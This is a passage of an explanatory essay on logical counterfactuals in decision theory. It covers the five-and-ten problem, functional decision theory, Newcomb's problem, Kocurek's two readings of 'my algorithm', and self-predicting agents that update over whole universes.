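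The post therefore gives the agent an operation that builds a new program, which makes a specified choice in one specified situation and otherwise does what the agent would do. The agent evaluates its options by looking for proofs of sentences such as "the universe pays *x* to the program that takes the five here, and *y* to the program that takes the ten here". Both programs could exist, and running the universe with each of them shows that *x* is 5 and *y* is 10. The agent never supposes that its own code outputs something it does not output. It cannot use Löb's theorem as a shortcut to a proof, because the behavior of these simple programs does not depend on what the agent can prove. The method had not been checked in a theorem prover when the post was written, but it seems to work for the two bills.

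It also seems to help with the simplest version of Troll Bridge. A program that crosses no matter what it can prove gets 10 if arithmetic is consistent and −10 if not. If arithmetic proves only truths, it cannot prove either result, so the agent rightly remains uncertain about the bridge. If the agent could also give a high probability to arithmetic being consistent, it would cross. It is less clear whether this helps with the other version, because the troll there cares why the agent crosses, and the substitute program crosses for no reason.

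A commenter called the method basically causal decision theory, because it sets the action by intervention and ignores whatever else depends on the agent's code. It may therefore fail on some of the problems that led people to proof-based methods. A later addition to the post gives an example in which another agent reads the agent's code and the method leads to mutual defection. Benson-Tilsen had considered a similar shortcut in 2014, searching for proofs about other programs in the agent's place, but set it aside because the aim was to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction.

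The substitution also needs a universe with a marked place where another program can be inserted. The post's universe has one because it takes the agent as an input. Demski and Garrabrant argue that whoever writes down a decision problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and that this division is most of what solving the problem requires. An agent inside the world isn't given that division, and has to work out which parts of the world would change if its code gave a different answer.

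## What would follow if the agent's own algorithm gave a different answer?

An agent that supposes its code gives a different answer also has to consider what else in the world runs that code. Soares and Fallenstein show why with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical, deterministic programs. Each knows that the other is identical, but they can't communicate. Each has to cooperate or defect, and each cares only about its own payoff:

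| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| The program cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| The program defects | 3 | 1 |

A program that follows causal decision theory evaluates each option by changing its own action and holding fixed whatever that action does not cause. Its action does not cause the copy's, so the program uses the same probability *p* that the copy cooperates for both options. Cooperating is then worth 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 2*p* + 1. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of *p*. The copy does the same calculation, so both defect and each gets 1.

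But for either program to get 3 or 0, two runs of the same code would have to give different results. The program could instead suppose that their shared code outputs "cooperate", so each gets 2, or "defect", so each gets 1. A program that compares its options this way cooperates for purely selfish reasons. Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently had the idea that an agent should vary the output of its algorithm, not just the physical output of its hardware.

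Many decision theorists, including David Lewis, hold that it is rational to defect even against a copy, because defecting pays 1 more whatever the copy does. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048, although the sum is still 7336. One can imagine this only by imagining a broken calculator. They also point out that "whatever the copy does" assumes the copy's action stays fixed, which is what the two sides disagree about. The argument therefore restates causal decision theory without giving independent support for it.

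### Choosing the output of a function

Yudkowsky and Soares call their alternative functional decision theory. An agent that follows it treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and chooses the output that would lead to the best outcome. In symbols, it takes the action *a* that maximises

E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

This is the expected value of the outcome, *V*, when the agent sets the output of its own decision procedure to *a*. *P* stands for the agent's probabilities, *x* for what it has observed, and *G* for a graph of what depends on what. "Do" denotes Pearl's intervention. Intervening on the procedure's output changes the agent's act and everything else that depends on the procedure, whereas an agent that follows causal decision theory intervenes on its physical act.

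The agent can use a variable for its own output without knowing its value, just as someone can write "let *s* be the sum of 6288 and 1048" before adding the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems "subjunctively depend" on a function when both of them compute it. Calculators in Paris and Tokyo that are adding the same numbers depend on the same sum, even if neither affects the other. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is only a correlation, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the owner in Paris had bought a green one.

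The best-known application is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A woman sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take both or only the opaque one. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty.

| What she imagines changing | Value of taking only the opaque box | Value of taking both |
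|---|---|---|
| Her act | $1,000,000 × *p* | $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 |
| The output of her decision function | $990,000 | $11,000 |

In the first row, *p* is the probability that the opaque box is full. Her act can't change it, so under causal decision theory she takes both boxes. In the second row, the predictor has worked out what her function outputs. The opaque box has a 99 per cent chance of being full if the output is "one box" and a 1 per cent chance if it is "both". With "both", she expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so she takes only the opaque box.

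Having worked this out, she is 99 per cent sure that the million is there. To consider taking both boxes after all, she has to imagine that her function has a different output, and in that world the opaque box is probably empty. She can reason this way without believing that her choice sends a signal into the past.

Evidential decision theory also normally favours taking one box, because learning that one had done so would be good news. It disagrees with functional decision theory about a case in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and enjoyment of smoking. An evidential agent abstains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A functional agent smokes, because the lesion does not compute anyone's decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares think the example is confused, however, because if everyone followed evidential decision theory, nobody would smoke,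 and smoking would not be correlated with cancer.

A story about Death makes a better case for functional decision theory. Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. Death has perfectly predicted where the man will be, and the man can stay or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000. A functional agent supposes that Death would have predicted either choice, so it stays and saves the money. A causal agent holds Death's location fixed. If it expects to stay, it expects Death in Damascus and wants to flee, but once it expects to flee, it wants to stay. Suppose someone then offers it a truly random coin for $1, which would give it a real 50 per cent chance of escaping. It refuses because it already evaluates its options as if one of them gave it at least a 50 per cent chance, even though it believes that Death will find it wherever it goes.

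Functional decision theory also has odd results. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box if it expects the woman to leave the $1,000 behind when she sees both boxes full. She does see both full. Under the theory, she should still leave the $1,000, because if her function output "both" when she saw the second box full, that box would probably be empty. She therefore has to imagine a world that conflicts with both what she sees and what her function outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this result and argue that the problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, where many people think the man should pay the driver. Someone who rejects paying in counterfactual mugging will probably also reject leaving the $1,000 and paying the driver.

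### Algorithms as nodes in a graph

The rule needs a graph that includes mathematical facts as well as causes. For the two identical programs, Soares and Fallenstein draw a node for the algorithm, with arrows to the program's action and to its copy's action. Both actions have arrows to the payoff. To assess an option, the program sets the algorithm's node to that option and follows the arrows to the payoff. This gives the right answer here, but nobody knows how to draw such graphs in general.

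One difficulty is recognising the same algorithm in different code. The copy might be in another programming language, or its author might have scrambled the code to disguise it. No method can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same output, because that problem is undecidable. Even a method that found every exact copy would not be enough. Suppose the opponent does what the program does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite 20 per cent of the time:

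- If the program's algorithm outputs "cooperate", it expects 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6.
- If its algorithm outputs "defect", it expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the opponent matches the program more than 75 per cent of the time. To calculate this, the program needs a graph in which the opponent's action depends on both the program's algorithm and chance. If the graph connected only exact copies, the program would treat the opponent as independent and defect.

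The other difficulty is working out how a change in one mathematical fact would affect others. An opponent whose code says "do what the agent does 80 per cent of the time" would clearly act differently if the agent's algorithm did. It is less clear how the change would affect an algorithm that tends to agree with the agent's but never refers to it, or one that relies on a rough model of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein describe an artificial agent playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own programmers, who can predict with 90 per cent accuracy whether it will cooperate. The programmers don't run its code in their heads, so it isn't obvious which of their thoughts would change.

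One could draw a graph with an arrow from each mathematical fact to the facts it explains. If 2 divided 17, then 17 would not be prime, because a prime has no divisors except 1 and itself. But 2 + 2 would still be 4, since that does not depend on what divides 17. The graph also has to show how several reasons combine, because removing one reason for a fact does not always reverse the fact. If 2 did not divide 12, for example, 12 would still not be prime, because 3 would still divide it. Experiments can't reveal these dependencies, because nobody can make 2 divide 17 and watch what happens. Yudkowsky and Soares call discovering them perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and they are unsure whether Pearl's framework can solve it.

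Yudkowsky and Soares are nevertheless hopeful, because mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", even though either this claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a mathematician who doesn't know whether the conjecture is true is like the codebreaker before she found her proof. An agent that knows its own output is like the codebreaker after she found it. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that the agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a prediction of its action would change. People can often answer such questions when they notice that somebody is predicting them.

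Yudkowsky and Soares considered having the agent imagine using a different function, instead of imagining that its own function had a different output. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem has studied the function the agent actually uses. If the agent imagines changing only its own function, the prediction stays the same, so the agent takes both boxes. To change the prediction too, the agent has to imagine that the predictor treats the old function as if it behaved like the new one, which brings back the original problem of supposing that a function has a different output.

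### Two meanings of "my algorithm"

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that most agents don't need to suppose anything impossible. A woman whose phone number ends in 4 might say "if my phone number ended in 7, I could remember it". She means whatever number the phone company gave her, and it could have given her one ending in 7. Her supposition would be impossible if "my phone number" named the string of digits she actually has, because that string could not have ended in 7.

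"My algorithm outputs *b*" also has two readings. On the *de re* reading, "my algorithm" refers to the particular mathematical function the agent uses. If that function doesn't output *b*, it could not have done so. On the *de dicto* reading, "my algorithm" means whatever function the agent uses, which may differ from world to world, so the sentence is contingent. Yudkowsky and Soares use the *de re* reading.

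Kocurek thinks the contingent reading gives the answers that defenders of the theory want about Newcomb's problem, the lesion and Death. If the woman's algorithm, whatever it was, output "one box", the predictor would very likely have predicted that. This seems to answer the objection that the predictor studied the old function, since in the imagined world it studied a different one. But she must already have the different algorithm when the predictor studies it. If the closest world is one where her algorithm changes a moment before she chooses, the prediction stays the same, and she would again take both boxes.

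The contingent reading also suits people better, because few people know which function describes their decisions. A person working out expected values therefore has to allow for several functions. Asking what would follow if one particular function had a different output would not help her, because she does not know whether that function is hers.

An agent cannot avoid the impossible reading if it satisfies a principle Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. Such an agent is certain that it would still use its actual function even if its algorithm had a different output. Under modest further assumptions, the two readings are then equivalent. The principle violates Nolan's condition that possible worlds are always closer than impossible ones. The agent could suppose that it used another function, which is possible, but it instead considers an impossible world where the same function gives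 a different output.

Kocurek allows that a few people might satisfy the principle, perhaps after years of therapy or a series of brain scans. A decision theorist might also become so convinced of a theory that she is certain she would follow it whatever it recommended. The principle is a more natural assumption for artificial agents that can read their own source code, the agents functional decision theory was originally meant for. But reading its own code isn't enough to make an agent satisfy the principle, just as the woman knows her phone number and can still suppose that she had a different one.

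### Probabilities after a contradiction

To calculate an expected value, an agent that does suppose the impossible needs probabilities in the world it imagines. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has raised the worry that imaging on a contradiction breaks the laws of probability. Suppose that it is both raining and not raining:

1. After imaging, "it is raining and it is not raining" has probability 1.
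2. An "and" sentence is never more probable than either of its parts. So "it is raining" has probability 1, and so does "it is not raining".
3. The probability of "not A" is always 1 minus the probability of A. So "it is not raining" has probability 0.

Lines 2 and 3 conflict. Kocurek replies that the argument uses "not" in two senses. When a theorist states the laws of probability, "not A" means that A fails to hold. The agent she describes may use the word differently. For example, an intuitionistic logician may be less than certain of "A or not A" in his own sense of "not", although it is certain that A either holds or fails to hold. Kocurek therefore uses separate symbols for the theorist's logical words and the agent's. The conflict then disappears:

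| Statement | Probability after imaging |
|---|---|
| The agent's sentence "it is raining" holds. | 1 |
| The agent's sentence "it is not raining" holds. | 1 |
| The agent's sentence "it is raining" fails to hold. | 0 |

The first and third numbers add up to 1, as the laws of probability require. The laws don't constrain the sum of the first two, because in the imagined world the agent's "not" no longer means "fails to hold".

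This shows that the probabilities can be coherent, but not what they should be. Kocurek suggests that an agent finds out what follows from an impossible supposition by reinterpreting the words in it. The agent looks for combinations of a world and an interpretation that make the supposition true, and checks whether the conclusion is also true in them. People can often tell what would follow if a word meant something else, which would explain how they can know that some counterpossibles are true.

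Suppose the program with the two bills reinterprets "my code yields ten". It could let "my code" name a similar function that returns ten, and then it gets ten dollars. It could also let "ten" mean five, and then its code yields "ten" but it gets five dollars. The second interpretation doesn't help it choose. Kocurek says that only reasonable interpretations count, but that what is reasonable depends on the context, so in a sense the problem remains. He also suggests that artificial agents could learn from typical problems which rankings of worlds, or which graphs, earn them the most. This might produce agents that choose well, but he would still prefer an account of how an agent should assess these probabilities.

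### Doing without the impossible supposition

Some decision theorists would rather give up logical counterfactuals. Their standard case is a robot that takes action X, later runs a simulation of its own source code, A, and finds that A outputs X. The robot remembers feeling that it could have taken action Y. If it concludes that A could have output Y, it has supposed something logically impossible.

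One proposal is that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. Before it acted, the robot did not know what it would do, so it could look for true material conditionals such as "if I take Y, I get at least five dollars" and choose the action with the best guaranteed result. The conditionals about Y stop being useful once it knows that it took X. This proposal avoids the impossible world, but an observer who already knows what the robot will do can't use the same conditionals to judge whether it chose well. Because proof-based agents use these same conditionals, the problem of spurious proofs also returns. One critic suggests using conditional probabilities like Popper's instead, and claims that an agent with suitable ones can avoid both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge.

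Another proposal is that the robot would have had different code. If it had taken Y, its code would have been some other program B, and it would have read B when it looked. This is close to Kocurek's contingent reading, and it holds even for a robot that has read its code. The proof that A outputs X is no longer a problem, because it implies nothing about a robot that runs B. However, this supposition changes the past, because the programmers would have written B, and something must have led them to do so, perhaps a different random event years earlier.

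Suppose the robot has gone left many times, and left has always paid $10. To consider going right, it has to imagine code that goes right despite this experience. Programmers who write such code might live in a very different world, perhaps one where going right usually pays $100. The robot might then go right because of the payoffs in a world that is not its own. A defender of the proposal answered that keeping the code fixed is even stranger, because the robot would have to imagine that a program designed to find the best option picks right when left is obviously best. That may be so, but the strangeness matters only if it affects the payoffs. With the code fixed, the robot could still assume that right pays what it always did, whereas searching for the most plausible origin of different code may change that assumption.

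The robot could leave this history out by using a coarser model of itself. This model could have a single node for "I take Y", "my code outputs Y" and "my programmers don't see Y as a mistake". The robot sets the node to Y and works out the consequences. It doesn't need to work out how the code could have output Y, because the model doesn't contain the code. People seem to do much the same. Someone can wonder what would happen if she took the five-dollar bill without working out how her neurons could have produced that choice.

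A robot that already plans with simplified models might therefore handle logical counterfactuals without a special theory. But it still has to decide what to combine in one node. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the node has to include the copy's action, or the robot will defect. An opponent's action can't go into the same node if it matches the robot's only 80 per cent of the time. So the robot has to recognise which parts of the world depend on its algorithm, although it may learn this from experience.

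### Agents that predict themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that predicts its own actions as well as how the world will respond to them. In most mathematical models of learning agents, the agent predicts only the world's response and treats its actions as coming from outside. Each hypothesis in their framework is a "universe" that describes the agent and its surroundings together. After every action and every observation, the agent uses Bayes' rule to reduce the weight of the universes that predicted them badly.

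An action is therefore evidence about the rest of the universe. Suppose an agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma gives these probabilities to four kinds of universe:

| | The opponent cooperates | The opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| The agent defects | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Given that the agent cooperates, the opponent has an 80 per cent chance of cooperating too, so the agent expects 1.6. Given that the agent defects, it expects 1.4. These are the same values as in the graph with the 80 per cent opponent, but here the agent only had to expect similar agents to behave similarly, without having to recognise anyone's algorithm or decide which mathematical facts depend on which. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent will have some expectation of this kind if it gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, because a universe has a shorter description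 when its agents have parts in common.

The agent thus follows a form of evidential decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues don't use functional decision theory because they find it hard to formalise for long sequences of decisions and it is not closely related to today's large predictive models. These models estimate conditional probabilities, which suits an evidential agent, and don't easily allow interventions.

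Their agents act as if their actions decide which universe they live in. In a deterministic universe, everything the agent will do is already settled. When it considers an action, it rules out every universe where it does something else, and it picks the action whose remaining universes are most rewarding. This resembles the view that deciding is only finding out which world is actual, but it adds a worked-out procedure for choosing. The agent also doesn't need worlds where its code does something impossible, because a universe with a different action can contain a different agent.

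### An action with probability zero

An agent that can work out its own choice gives every other action probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein left open how an agent could calculate an expected value given that its algorithm outputs something it does not output. The approaches deal with this in different ways:

| Approach | What happens when the agent is certain it will not take an action |
|---|---|
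| Evidential decision theory | The agent leaves the action out of the comparison. |
| Functional decision theory | The agent sets its output by intervention, so it never divides by the probability. |
| Kocurek's contingent reading | Imaging moves the probability to worlds where the agent uses another algorithm. |
| No fact about untaken actions | All the material conditionals are true, so the agent has to choose before it is certain or use a safeguard such as the chicken rule. |
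| Different source code | The agent's model of the world predicts a result for every policy, including those it does not follow. |
| Coarser self-model | The model omits the code, so it does not settle what the agent will do. |
| Agents that predict themselves | The agent never gives any action probability zero. |

Leaving the action out is the worst of these. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential agent certain it will take $1 can't consider taking $100, so it takes the $1. An intervention avoids this, but only if the agent has the right graph. One could also try to define functional decision theory with conditional probabilities instead of interventions, but Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody has a suitable definition of probability conditional on a false mathematical statement.

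Meulemans and colleagues require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent gives every possible sequence of actions and observations a positive probability. Including one universe where everything happens at random is enough. The conditional probabilities are then always defined, but they may still be badly wrong. Suppose the program with the two bills assigns 99.9 per cent probability to a universe where it takes the five and gets five dollars, and 0.1 per cent to a random universe, where it takes either bill with equal probability and gets $0, $1, $5 or $10 with equal probability. If it takes the ten, it must be in the random universe, so it expects $4. If it takes the five, it expects almost exactly $5. So it takes the five, gets five dollars, and becomes even more confident that it is in the first universe.

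This program predicts accurately because the first universe correctly describes everything that happens. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent's predictions become accurate if the true universe is among its hypotheses, but the proof covers only the history that the agent lives through. They therefore distinguish agents that do what is best according to their own beliefs from agents that do what is best given how things really depend on one another, and they need extra conditions to get from the first to the second. If the program considered a wider range of universes, some of them would pay ten dollars for taking the ten, and its choice would depend on how much weight it gave them. An agent that follows functional decision theory would take the ten at once, but only if somebody gave it a graph showing that the universe pays out whatever its function outputs.
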